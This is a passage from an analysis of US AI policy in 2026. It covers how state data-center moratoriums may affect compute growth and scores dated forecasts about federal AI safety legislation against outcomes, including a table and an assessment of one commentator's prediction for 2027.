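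State and local governments may slow AI sooner than Congress does. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data-center capacity, according to Hashim. If American computing capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for global chip sales, stopping 45% of that growth for a full year would leave capacity about 27% lower than it would have been. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies can move construction to other states, to other countries and "even into space", as Newton pointed out. The analysts in Revell's article expected AI spending to remain strong in 2027.

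### How the forecasts did

Several people made dated predictions about federal AI policy that can now be compared with events.

| Date | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Transformer: Trump will probably repeal Biden's AI order and replace it | Right; he did both within four days of taking office |
| June 2026 | Transformer: the Obernolte–Trahan bill "may not get far" | Right so far |
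| September 10, 2026 | Gold: senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill within about a week | They did not |
| Mid-September 2026 | Kennedy: no AI bill will pass before the election | Right |
| November 4, 2026 | Hashim: a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027 | Undecided |

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* makes the June forecast in its headline. What Gold reported did not happen, but Gold had reported it only as a possibility, so this was not much of a mistake. The pessimists did well, but their forecasts were easy to make because most bills fail. Answering "no" to every question about a new restriction would have been right every time in this Congress.

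Hashim's forecast is much bolder. He expects tough safety standards, narrower preemption, and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, which would delay their release. He thinks Trump might sign such a bill, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who led him into this defeat. Hashim also expects AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029.

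The House seems likely to vote on a bill in that time, since Democrats won't need any Republicans there. The Senate is probably less likely than not to pass one by spring, because supporters of standards and supporters of bans would first have to agree on a text and then find several Republicans who would accept it. Trump is even less likely to sign one, since he was calling the risks a hoax in September.

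Newton's comparison with social media is another reason for caution. Members of both parties spent years after the 2016 election promising to regulate social media companies, but Congress never passed anything meaningful, which left the job mostly to judges and juries.
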